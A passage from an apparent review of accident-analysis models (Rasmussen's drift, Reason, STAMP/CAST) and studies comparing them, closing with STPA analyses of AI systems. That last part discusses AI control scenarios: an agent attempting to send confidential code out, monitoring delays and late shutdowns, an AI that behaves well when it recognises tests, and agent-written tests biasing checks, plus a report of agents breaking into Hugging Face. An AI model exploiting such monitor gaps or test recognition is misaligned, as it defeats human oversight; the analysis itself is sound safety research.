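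This result complicates Rasmussen's picture. In his diagram, managers move towards danger because it saves money, but in the NASA model they give up safety and save almost nothing. The pressure therefore rests partly on a mistaken belief about what haste achieves. Better information might weaken that pressure, which would cost less than opposing it indefinitely with safety campaigns. But the figures come from a model and depend on how much rework the modellers assumed haste would cause. They also describe the development of one unusual kind of product. Shortening a routine maintenance task may well save time for years before it causes any harm.

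Other researchers have turned Rasmussen's diagram into equations, and their simulations reproduce the migration he described. The simulations show that his account is consistent, but they are weak evidence that organisations behave this way, because the modellers built the pressures into the equations.

### Measuring the movement

Field measurements of drift are rarer. One comes from an anaesthesia ward where a new rule required doctors to record, the day before an operation, which drugs they would use. Maurice, Auroy and Vincent (2010), in *The natural lifespan of a safety policy*, checked 717 patient records without telling the staff. The records came from before the rule, just after it, and 6 and 12 months later. Compliance rose to as much as 86% for some items and then fell. A major trigger for the decline was that a senior colleague did not comply.

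Unlike the accident reports, the study measured the same thing repeatedly, and no disaster prompted it. It also suggests a cause that Rasmussen's two pressures leave out, because doctors were apparently copying a higher-ranking colleague as well as saving effort. But it covers one rule in one ward, and it measures how far doctors moved from the rule, not how far they moved towards harming a patient.

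Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006), in *Violations and migrations in health care*, give a reason to distinguish violations from drift. They argue that violations may be a sign of a very safe system, because people can only violate constraints that exist. Most violations have limited consequences for safety, and hospitals tolerate them because they often improve performance and make work more satisfying. An investigator who counted every violation as a step towards the boundary would find drift in every hospital.

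Software makes the path easier to record. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, criticizes Rasmussen's diagram for specifying no variables, units or measurable boundaries, and tries to supply them for one case. When a call from one program to another fails, the first program can retry it. Retries rescue some calls but add work, so a company may set a limit on them. Krasnovsky recorded eight runs of a test system and measured what share of all attempts were retries. At one point, two of the runs had the same share, 20 retries among 120 attempts (16.7%, against a limit of 50%). Someone who looked only at that figure would have judged the two runs equally safe, although the share had been falling in one and rising in the other.

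In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky gradually shifted processing power between the parts of a system. Two versions of his monitoring method each detected all 250 shifts, and each raised a false alarm in fewer than 4% of the 250 runs without a shift. Gradual movement can be measured, at least in a system whose engineers can count everything. But Krasnovsky scripted the faults and chose the limits, and he says that nobody has yet connected those limits to real failures of service. His measurements also do not cover the organisational pressures that Rasmussen thought drove the movement.

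### Where is the boundary?

The figure of 100 weeks depends on an invented distance to the boundary. In a real organisation nobody knows that distance, and people usually learn where the boundary was by crossing it. Rasmussen's diagram has a second line, short of the true boundary, that marks where people perceive the boundary to be. The gap between the two lines is the margin for error, and people who cross the perceived boundary without harm have reason to think it was too cautious.

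The organisation's own position is uncertain too. *Going Solid*, an article that applies Rasmussen's model to patient safety, describes an operating point that moves continuously because the environment keeps changing. Near misses could help to locate both the point and the boundary, but reports of them are unreliable evidence. Marais and Leveson report that when the US Federal Aviation Administration promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, reports tripled, and when it withdrew the promise they fell to about a sixth, though the actual danger had presumably changed much less. Marais and Leveson also describe how a successful safety programme can undermine itself. It reduces incidents, so people have fewer reminders of danger, managers move money from safety to performance, and the system becomes less safe while its record still looks excellent.

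Rasmussen knew that his approach depended on finding the boundary in advance. He thought analysts could do this for tightly coupled, well-understood plants, such as power stations, by working out the conditions under which the defences hold. For less structured work, he called it a research problem. Until somebody solves it, drift has the same defect as the latent condition. After an accident, an investigator can always describe the organisation's earlier changes as movement towards it, and if no accident happens, a proponent can say that the organisation has not drifted far enough yet. The claim becomes testable only if somebody chooses a quantity beforehand, measures it repeatedly and shows that it is connected to harm. Maurice and colleagues did the first two, as did Krasnovsky for software, but neither showed a connection to harm.

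### AI developers: drift or decision?

The pressures Rasmussen described are easy to find in the AI industry. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list conditions that precede disasters, including a permanent culture of rush and incentives that shift effort from safety to new functions, and they think people who work in information technology will recognise them. Their account of "drift towards failure" adds that organisations undervalue maintenance, including the discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary. Their evidence about outcomes comes mostly from older industries. Boeing, for example, suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in the 737 MAX under business pressure, and argued to regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues show that AI developers face conditions in which other organisations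 have drifted, but they do not measure whether any AI developer has done so.

To tell drift from deliberate policy, an investigator has to look at how a change came about. Drift consists of many small changes, each with a local justification, and nobody compares the latest state with the first. A policy change has a date and was approved by someone who can be held to it. Krasnovsky's measurements suggest a second distinction, between changes in the system and changes in the limit. When he lowered the limit on retries from 50% to 20%, the program behaved exactly as before, but its margin shrank from 33.3 percentage points to 3.3. A company that loosens a limit widens its margin, so it will look safer by its own standard without having changed anything it does.

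Anthropic moved the limit itself when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy is the company's published statement of the safeguards its models require, so revising it is a deliberate decision, and calling it drift would hide the fact that people made it. But deliberate decisions can still follow Rasmussen's gradient. In his study of shipping accidents, he found that competition had neutralised the insurers and national administrations that were supposed to restrain shipowners, and that the industry also influenced legislators. A company that writes its own limits sets the boundary while under commercial pressure. A single revision cannot show whether that pressure is loosening the policy over time. A series of revisions could, if each version were compared with the first as well as with its predecessor, because a policy that loosens a little each time always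 looks similar to the previous version.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training in August and again in September. These pauses were also deliberate, and they fit Rasmussen's idea of a counter-pressure. How much such a pause achieves depends on what the company does during it. In the toy calculation, stopping all movement for four weeks only postpones the crossing by four weeks. If the organisation also repairs its safeguards in that time and regains 2 units of margin, it gains another 20 weeks. If it also changes whatever was causing the drift, the benefit lasts. The need for a second pause so soon after the first could mean that the pressure returned once the counter-pressure stopped, as Rasmussen would expect. It could equally mean that the company had started to look harder and was finding existing problems, just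 as pilots reported more near-collisions when it was safe to report them.

Shorter safety testing would be the best candidate for drift in Rasmussen's sense. A developer could cut a few days of testing from each release without anyone deciding to test less overall, and every release that went well would seem to justify the next cut. Testing time is also measurable, so a developer could record it for each model, along with the number of checks that managers waived. These figures would need careful interpretation, because automated tests may do in a day what people used to do in a week, and a more capable model may need more testing than its predecessor for the same level of confidence.

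Outsiders rarely have such figures. They see published policies and announced pauses, which are deliberate, but not the small adjustments between them. The public record of AI developers will therefore tend to look like a series of decisions whether or not the companies are also drifting.

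## Comparative studies and experiments: do the methods find different causes?

Investigators can describe almost any accident in Reason's, Rasmussen's or Leveson's terms, so the descriptions alone cannot show which account is more useful. Some researchers have applied several methods to one accident, and others have run experiments comparing people who use different methods on the same task. Their results bear on three questions about STAMP: whether it finds causes that other methods miss, whether it leads to different repairs, and whether two analysts using it reach the same result.

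These comparisons also use two other methods, AcciMap and HFACS. AcciMap is Rasmussen's layered diagram, the kind he drew for the oil truck, with government at the top, physical events at the bottom, and arrows for the influences between them. HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, is a checklist based on Reason's model that analysts use to sort the human causes of an accident into fixed categories.

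### A derailment under three methods

On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed on a set of points near Grayrigg in north-west England. One passenger died and 30 people suffered serious injuries. The bars that held the movable rails in position had failed one after another. The manager of that section of track had offered to combine a routine inspection, due five days before the derailment, with one of his own, but he forgot to check the points. The routine inspection should have revealed the damage.

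Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with three methods. Underwood applied a model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had developed from Reason's, and applied STAMP by following the steps of CAST. Waterson drew the AcciMap. Both worked from the official investigation report, then reviewed each other's results and discussed them until they agreed.

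All three analyses include the missed inspection and trace causes up to the management of Network Rail, the company that runs the track. The ATSB chart and the AcciMap link events, decisions and conditions with arrows. The STAMP analysis also sets out who was responsible for what and what information they received. Underwood and Waterson conclude that only STAMP shows how missing feedback affected managers' decisions.

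The two analyses differ less than they seem to. Underwood and Waterson's ATSB chart has boxes for the underreporting of faults, a lack of knowledge about the condition of the equipment, and information systems badly set up for analysing faults. A STAMP analyst would call each of these missing or inadequate feedback. The ATSB chart treats them as organisational weaknesses, so it records the facts but leaves an engineer to work out who needed the information. Underwood and Waterson remark that STAMP's ineffective controls represent the same thing as the holes in the Swiss cheese model.

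No method could have found a cause that the official report omitted, because the report was the only source. The methods did reveal gaps in the report. Waterson had nothing to enter at the government level of the AcciMap. CAST requires analysts to examine how the control structure changed over time. Network Rail's had changed a great deal since the company took over the railway in 2002, but Underwood could not tell whether those changes had made it less safe. The ATSB analysis was more complete, perhaps only because the model requires less information. An investigator who is still collecting evidence would benefit from knowing about such gaps, but she can fill them only if the evidence exists and she has time to look for it.

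STAMP took about twice as long as either of the other methods. Underwood and Waterson attribute this to its having more steps and requiring information about the system's structure. They think AcciMap would have taken about as long if Waterson had added two companion diagrams by Svedung and Rasmussen, one of the decision-makers and one of the communication between them. The extra time therefore seems to come from describing responsibilities and feedback, whichever method an analyst uses. Underwood and Waterson suggest the ATSB model for professional investigators, who work under commercial and legal pressure, and STAMP for researchers, who are freer to be thorough.

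This comparison has two weaknesses as a test of Reason against Leveson. Underwood carried out both analyses, so the later one benefited from what he had learned in the earlier one. The ATSB model also differs a good deal from the simple picture of cheese slices, because the bureau had given technical problems more room and taken its chart format from AcciMap. Comparing STAMP with the slices alone would probably have favoured STAMP more strongly, but Reason never meant the slices as a method of analysis.

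### A gorge and a ferry

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP by applying them to the drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk through the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand. Separate analysts applied the three methods independently, and their results differed significantly. The paper recommends adding a list of typical failures in the relevant field to AcciMap, which would in effect combine Rasmussen's layers with a checklist like HFACS.

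When one person analyzes an accident with both methods, the first analysis can influence the second. Using a different analyst for each method avoids this, but if the HFACS and STAMP analysts report different causes, the difference may come from the methods or from the people. Separating these explanations requires at least two analysts for each method.

In *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018) compared four studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP, and counted how many causal factors the studies shared. The two STAMP studies overlapped by 65% and the two AcciMap studies by 38%. The overlap between studies that used different methods was as low as 8%.

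These figures are better evidence that the method matters. If the differences came only from the analysts, two studies with different methods should overlap about as much as two with the same method. But there are only four studies, and the scores are imprecise. An earlier conference version of the comparison (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017) gave 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap. Changes of that size may reflect only different judgements about when two descriptions refer to the same cause.

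Such judgements also make the 8% hard to interpret. Suppose one analyst of the retailer's refund agent writes "the finance department limited only single transactions" and another writes "the clerk received no feedback on total payouts". A researcher comparing the two lists could count two causes or one. An overlap of 8% may mean that AcciMap and STAMP lead analysts to different facts, or to different descriptions of the same facts. The Grayrigg charts suggest that at least part of the difference is in the descriptions.

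Filho and colleagues use the overlap between the methods as a measure of validity. This is questionable because overlap would be low for two good methods that look for different things and high for two bad methods with the same blind spot.

### An experiment with students

None of these researchers could check a list of causes against a complete one, because nobody has a complete list for a real accident. Experiments do not remove this problem, but they let researchers assign methods to people at random.

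Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two older methods: fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forward from the ways each component could fail to their effects. The researchers randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: anti-lock brakes, a train door controller, and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training and two hours of work for each analysis.

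At the end of each task, the group merged its members' findings into one list of safety requirements for the software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured each technique's share of all the requirements reported ("recall"), the share of requirement types it covered ("coverage"), and the time it took. The table gives the averages.

| Technique | Share of requirements | Types covered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
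| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two methods, and the students rated it about as easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it the most thorough of the three but the least efficient, because they define efficiency as time alone. STPA is slightly ahead in share of requirements per hour, at about 23% of the combined total against 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have continued with more time.

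The word "recall" suggests the proportion of all real requirements that a technique found, but the researchers divided by the total the students had reported. The three average scores, 0.443, 0.326 and 0.231, add up to exactly 1. If two groups had reported the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total, the scores would add up to more than 1. Either no requirement came up twice, which is unlikely because all three groups studied the same brakes, or the total includes duplicates. If it does, a technique could score 44% without finding any requirement that the others missed.

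Coverage suits the question better because it counts kinds of requirement, but on this measure STPA's advantage over FMEA shrinks to about seven percentage points. That is less than the spread among the three reports for either technique. The types of requirement also came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which includes categories such as missing feedback. Fault trees and FMEA were not designed to look for those, so the measure somewhat favoured STPA.

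The experiment was smaller than its number of participants suggests. Each group handed in one list, so the comparison of requirements rests on nine reports, three for each technique. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that the sample was small and that students may not represent professionals. No one judged whether the additional requirements were important. A group could produce a longer list by including every conceivable way a train door could open too late, rather than only the two likely ones, without making the train any safer. The test at the fertiliser plant was biased towards STPA, but the analysts' findings could be checked against an actual fire.

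There is qualified evidence that STAMP's methods find causes that fault trees miss, since fault trees covered far fewer types of requirement. In the Stuttgart experiment, their advantage over FMEA was mainly that they found more requirements, rather than more types of requirement. The one detailed comparison with a well-developed method based on Reason found differences mainly in how clearly the causes were set out.

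### Do the repairs differ?

There is much less evidence about repairs, although they matter more to anyone running a railway or a refund agent. CAST ends with recommendations, but Underwood and Waterson omitted that step as outside their study's scope. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether the extra time spent on STAMP would have changed anything at Network Rail.

In the Sewol comparison, the two STAMP studies produced a wider range of recommendations, spread across several levels of the system, while the AcciMap studies tended to recommend changes to the system as a whole. One would expect this difference, because a STAMP analyst examines each controller in turn and can suggest something for each, whereas an AcciMap shows how the parts of the system are connected. According to the conference version, however, each study's recommendations also reflected its analyst's focus and knowledge.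 A maritime engineer and a specialist in regulation could presumably apply the same method to the ferry and recommend different things.

A wider range of recommendations is an advantage if the additional ones address real weaknesses and somebody carries them out. But a company with 40 recommendations and money for ten has to choose, and STAMP gives it little help because Leveson avoids ranking causes. None of these comparisons tracked which recommendations were adopted or whether they prevented anything. On present evidence, the method probably changes what analysts recommend, but it's unknown whether the new recommendations are better.

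### Would another analyst agree?

Leveson criticises event chains for depending on who draws them, so control structures should be tested to see whether they depend less on the analyst. Underwood and Waterson had rated the reliability of STAMP and the ATSB model as moderate and AcciMap's as low, but they called these ratings subjective. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a formal test of AcciMap, STAMP with CAST, and AcciNet, a newer method that links an accident's causes to a network of tasks.

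The participants worked in safety or human factors and attended two one-day workshops in Queensland, four weeks apart. At both, they learned the three methods, practised on the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster, and then spent an hour with each method analysing another accident alone. Forty-three people came to the first workshop, but some withdrew or gave incomplete answers, so the researchers could compare the first and second analyses of 30. To measure agreement between people, they compared every pair of second analyses from ten of the more experienced participants.

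The participants received a finished list of contributory factors to classify, so they did not have to find any causes. With AcciMap, they put 37 factors on eight levels and drew the links between them. With STAMP, they assigned 17 factors to 14 control and feedback channels in a ready-made control structure and chose a type of control or feedback failure for each factor.

The researchers scored agreement with a correlation coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. With *H* for the choices that both analyses contain, *F* for those only in the first, *M* for those only in the second, and *C* for the possible choices that neither contains, it is

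(*H* × *C* − *F* × *M*) ÷ √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)).

Suppose two analysts put each of 17 factors into one of 14 places and agree on ten of them. Then *H* is 10, *F* and *M* are both 7, and *C* is the remaining 214 of the 238 possible placements. The coefficient is 2,091 ÷ 3,757, or about 0.56. This is higher than any of the overall scores in the test, although agreeing on ten of 17 factors sounds poor for people working from the same list.

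| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP with CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Analysts were about equally inconsistent with themselves whichever method they used, but agreement between analysts was significantly better with STAMP than with the other two methods. STAMP also had the higher overlap in the Sewol comparison, which measured agreement quite differently. Even with STAMP, though, an analyst repeated only about 54% of her own choices after a month, and two analysts shared about 57%, both below the 80% the researchers regarded as acceptable.

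People were less consistent in linking and classifying factors than in placing them. With AcciMap, they repeated 76% of their placements of factors on levels but only 36% of the links they had drawn, and two different analysts shared 27% of their links. This is a serious weakness because the links are an AcciMap's explanation of the accident. With STAMP, people repeated 66% of their assignments of factors to channels, but only 43% of their choices about what kind of control or feedback failure each factor was. Analysts could differ in the same way over the chemical reactor's computer. The choice affects the repair, since an analyst who decides that the refund clerk received too little feedback will recommend a better display, while one who decides that nobody set a constraint will recommend a cap.

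Two analysts agreed on these types of failure more often (56%) than one analyst agreed with her own analysis from a month earlier. This is probably because the comparison between analysts included only the more experienced participants and used only the second workshop, after everyone had trained twice. If so, training improves agreement, and the scores depend partly on training as well as on the method. Only two of the 30 participants had rated their knowledge of STAMP as medium or high before they started.

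Other features of the test probably made STAMP look better than it would in practice. Participants had fewer factors to handle than in AcciMap, and classifying a factor is easier to repeat than drawing links freely among 37 of them. They were also given the control structure. The researchers expected less agreement if participants had drawn their own, which would have meant deciding where the structure begins and ends, a step Leveson's critics would call arbitrary. The agreement measured is therefore something like an upper limit for people with this amount of training.

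Analysts who agree could all be making the same mistake. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier test of the same three methods, compared practitioners' analyses with those of experts. The correlation was again only weak to moderate for every method. This comparison still measures agreement with experts rather than with the facts, though it is hard to think of a better standard when nobody can rerun the accident.

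Different analysts do not reliably reach the same result, although they do so more often with STAMP than with AcciMap. Neither the Sewol comparison nor the workshops included a method based on Reason, so whether STAMP also produces more agreement than such a method remains open. None of these studies covers Perrow's account, because it has no step-by-step method. The studies therefore cannot show whether two investigators would agree that a given accident was a system accident in his sense.

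These studies also provide little evidence about AI. The derailment, gorge and ferry accidents did not involve it, and the students in Stuttgart analysed conventional control software. The Queensland workshops did use an accident involving AI, in which an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. But the participants received a list of the contributory factors, so they never had to find out what had gone wrong in the car's software or in the company testing it.

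## Studies of AI systems and of groups of AI incidents

Several researchers have applied STPA, CAST and related methods to AI. Some looked for hazards in an AI system before any accident, and others started from records of past harm. If control analysis makes the choice between a latent condition and a system accident obsolete, their studies should include causes or remedies that an investigator using the older accounts would have missed.

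### A research agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) models an AI company whose developers use an agent to run experiments on confidential code. The agent can read and write files and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The sketch comes from AI control, a field that designs safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to cause harm. "Control" has a narrower meaning there than in STAMP, where laws and maintenance schedules also count as controls.

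Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards and mapped 14 entities, including the agent, two models that monitor it, a person who audits suspicious work, and the developers who can shut everything down. He then focused on one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and analyzed four unsafe control actions in detail. In one, the developers notice the agent trying to send code outside the company but delay the shutdown. Mylius traced the delay to pressure to finish the research, a belief that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff's lack of authority over research managers. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory has no effect because of a bug, and nobody finds out because nothing checks the result.

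Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He compared his own list only with the safety case sketch, whose writers had not tried to be exhaustive. Nobody gave the same scenario to a second team with a different method, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might have led to similar results. To supply the missing comparison, he proposes a trial in which one or two people in an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat, compare their scenarios with those the company had already identified, and record the cost. He expects the cost to be modest, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led them to prevent at least four major incidents. But the pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, and one of the two people who reported it was Thomas, who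 wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson.

In the workshop paper *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a similar system, an agent that writes code inside a generic AI company, so the two analyses can be roughly compared.

| | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Losses listed | 6 | 6 |
| Hazards listed | 18 | 8 |
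| Control structure | 14 entities, including the internet | 3 controllers and the company's code |
| Loss of most interest | Theft of intellectual property | Loss of human control over code and infrastructure |
| Why a shutdown comes too late | Competitive pressure, false confidence, lack of authority | Slow decision procedure, missing or delayed feedback |

Both analyses include a shutdown that comes too late. A manager who read only Mylius would give the security staff more authority, while one who read only Carlucci and colleagues would speed up monitoring and approval. Carlucci and colleagues question published figures that include a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. With that delay, an agent that makes one change every two minutes has made 15 by the time the first warning arrives. If a manager then needs an hour to approve the shutdown, the agent has made 45 by the time it is stopped.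 Giving security staff the authority to act alone would remove the wait for approval but not the monitoring delay.

The table is not a fair test of whether analysts agree, because the two analyses concentrated on different losses and Carlucci and colleagues had read Mylius. Still, the table is consistent with the workshop results from Queensland, where people using STAMP often disagreed about what kind of control failure had occurred. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents, and they defend the methods as a way to make such judgements open to checking. They also used one language model to generate scenarios and another to group them, so they describe the result as a set of candidates.

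### What developers' published frameworks leave out

STPA was one of three methods that Carlucci and colleagues used. They began with STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which engineers apply to an early project document that describes who will control what. AI developers publish no such document, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, those companies' reports on their models, and legislation.

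They checked whether each control action had someone to carry it out and some feedback to guide it. The check produced about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in a model with 21 rows. The documents describe access restrictions, monitoring and code review in some detail, but they are much vaguer about who is in charge:

- Four control actions have no named person or team to carry them out. They are looking after the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting the agent, and reporting incidents.
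- Four mechanisms, such as the list of commands an agent may run without approval, enforce a policy that nobody is named as writing or updating.
- Somebody has the authority to widen an agent's use before an audit, but nobody has a matching authority to narrow it.

These are gaps in the published record, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that the companies lack the people whom the documents fail to identify. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that somebody there could stop work on the most capable models, but an outsider could not have identified that person from a published framework. The finding also matters legally, because California requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and submit summaries of their assessments.

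The third method Carlucci and colleagues used was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) of Erik Hollnagel, whom Leveson had criticised at length. A FRAM analyst describes a system as a set of activities that all vary a little from day to day, and looks for ways these ordinary variations could combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing the code, monitoring the agent, and setting policy. They found four patterns that could lead to a loss of control without any failure.

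In the pattern closest to Rasmussen's drift towards danger, the people who set policy make many small, reasonable decisions. They grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the rules for reviewers unchanged while the volume of code grows. The same policies govern the developer, the agent, the review and the monitoring, so all four weaken at once, as the four independent defences did under a shared maintenance budget in the earlier calculation. In a second pattern, a company replaces the model overnight while the monitoring remains adjusted to the old one.

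In the other two patterns, the checks are not independent of the agent. In one, the agent's code, tests and documentation become, over months, the standard by which reviewers and automatic checks judge its later work, so a systematic bias in the agent would also appear in the tests that should catch it. In the other, a reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with the code and tends to check whether the code matches the explanation. Giving reviewers more time would not solve this, because careful reviewers read the explanation too.

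Carlucci and colleagues reported dropping two further patterns that turned out to be unrealistic or trivial, which makes the remaining four more credible. The evidence is still weak because FRAM requires observing how people actually work, and the researchers had only published descriptions of how people should work. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not apply to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

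They also did not test the three methods against any others. They ruled out fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP in advance because these start from component failures, clear triggers or well-defined processes. The claim that capability tests and alignment benchmarks would not have revealed their findings is plausible, since those tests don't cover who reviews a company's policies. But an auditor with Reason's account in mind would ask who reviews them.

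### "Loss of control" in two senses

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, chose STAMP mainly because it explains accidents by a loss of control, which is also the name of a major concern in AI safety. But STAMP uses the phrase more broadly, for any case in which a system leaves its safe limits, such as the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. The International AI Safety Report, which Barrett and colleagues quote, reserves it for general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A method that explains the ferry accident well may have little to offer on such AI systems, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether theirs would apply to AI as capable as people or more so.

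They modelled the simplest case, in which human controllers supervise a process containing an AI model during normal operation. They left out management and regulators, groups of agents, and AI systems that act as controllers. For each part of the control loop, they asked how the properties of AI could make that part inadequate, and identified 16 loss scenarios.

Eleven of the 16 belong to the human controllers. Some are about rules, such as regulators falling behind the technology or a company depending on its AI too heavily to switch it off. Six are about the controllers' process model. In one of these, the AI behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests, and pursues other goals later. Barrett and colleagues treat this as an error in the humans' picture of the AI, though a researcher who trains models would more naturally call it a flaw in the AI. Both descriptions are correct,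 but the first leads to better testing and feedback, and the second to a change in training, which Barrett and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

Barrett and colleagues also write that control systems often accumulate vulnerabilities as organisations become complacent, until some event triggers several of them at once. They therefore say that investigators should look at the organisation instead of the trigger, and that companies should run regular audits to catch such weaknesses early. They attribute this to Leveson, but it is nearly the same as Reason's account of latent conditions, including the remedy.

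At one point they come close to Perrow, suggesting that if an AI system cannot be controlled, drawing its control structure may still help by showing designers that they should not build it. STAMP allows an analyst to reach that conclusion, although so far no published STPA analysis seems to have done so for an AI system.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their approach with any other. They cite Mylius as evidence that STPA works on AI. The agreement between the three studies is weaker support than it seems, because Sean Fillingham worked on both later studies and both teams thank Mylius for his advice.

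### Losses that people dispute

To demonstrate their approach, Barrett and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read private chats and report planned bombings. The only loss they list is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. An agent that wrongly reports hundreds of innocent people therefore causes no loss in the analysis, although the people in the chats would probably count false reports as a loss and the agency's own goals include keeping false alarms within limits.

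STPA was developed in industries where everyone agrees that a crash is bad, whereas people often disagree about which effects of AI are harmful. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) take up this problem in *From Silos to Systems*. They applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch program that predicts blood infections in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give each diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They met two researchers on the insulin project every month for eight months, and for the image generators they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. From this work they drew three control diagrams for each system and adapted STPA into a method called PHASE.

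Their three lists contain 14 losses. Only two are deaths or injuries. Seven concern performance, such as lost time, money or reputation, and five are social harms, including losses of privacy, creativity, and patients' comfort and autonomy. Rismani and colleagues recommend finding losses in existing catalogues of harm, in regulations and through research with the people affected. They concede that using PHASE does not guarantee that an analyst will be thorough, but argue that a written list lets critics see what is missing, as it does in the intelligence agency case.

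A longer list makes the constraints harder to state. An engineer can measure a patient's blood sugar and set a limit, but the constraint "the image generator must not reduce creativity" resembles the circular hazards that Leveson and Thomas warn against. Someone has to decide what counts as a reduction, which is what people already disagreed about when the analysis began.

Their most useful adaptation concerns whether the program controls its user. If one hospital lets doctors ignore the infection alarm, the alarm is feedback to them, but if another hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is a control action and the program is their controller. A test of the program's accuracy would give the same result in both hospitals, but a harmful false alarm calls for better training of doctors in the first and a different rule in the second.

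Rismani and colleagues also describe a class of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which a system's safeguards fail to keep up with its retraining, updates or wider use. This happens often in AI, but it also happens elsewhere. The outdated catalyst tests at Shell's Moerdijk plant are an older example.

The PHASE study did not compare its method with another on the same system. It argues that an audit of the alarm program alone could find the program acceptable and miss that a doctor trusts it too much. This is convincing as an argument, but a hospital could have found the same problem by watching a few doctors use the program. The study also acknowledges that a diagram of control and feedback represents collaboration and social influence poorly, and that the result depends on the analyst.

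### A hundred incidents and one control structure

Studies of past incidents rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms from AI systems in use, and other collections cover attacks on AI systems or wider controversies. Walsh and Schulker (2025) examined 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, a presentation from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They chose cases in which an identifiable person or organisation had suffered a tangible harm or narrowly escaped one.

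The 100 incidents involved only seven kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. Deaths, injuries and property damage were the most common losses. They occurred mainly with AI systems that move, where the usual hazard was a failure to keep a minimum distance. Losses of freedom, income or benefits were also common. They came mostly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the hazard was an unjustified penalty or a withheld benefit. Walsh and Schulker conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI, though the unsafe control actions and the remedies may be.

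The small number of categories is encouraging for anyone writing safety constraints, because a short list would have covered many cases. The proportions are less meaningful because they depend on which incidents journalists and volunteers noticed and which of those met the selection rule. That rule excluded intangible harms, including some of the social harms that Rismani and colleagues wanted to include.

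Database entries describe what happened but rarely record who controlled what. Walsh and Schulker applied CAST to only one of the 100 incidents, in which an American health system used an algorithm to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile, and referred others above the 55th to a doctor. Its developers had trained it to predict future insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Black patients in the programme were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

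In a population of 1,000, the algorithm would enrol about 30 people, refer 420 and do neither for the other 550. Anyone whose score was too low could miss both routes, and the programme would generate no information about them.

Walsh and Schulker examined four controllers. The administrators approved a model they could not inspect. The engineers chose the wrong measure, knew too little of the medical and social context, and received no information on how the model performed. The algorithm predicted claims instead of need. The doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias themselves. The analysis led to four recommendations:

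1. Include medical experts and a diverse panel in the design and review.
2. Train the model to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Publish anonymised results, so that doctors and patients can see differences between groups.
4. Consider giving the algorithm a smaller role, such as advising doctors or auditing their decisions.

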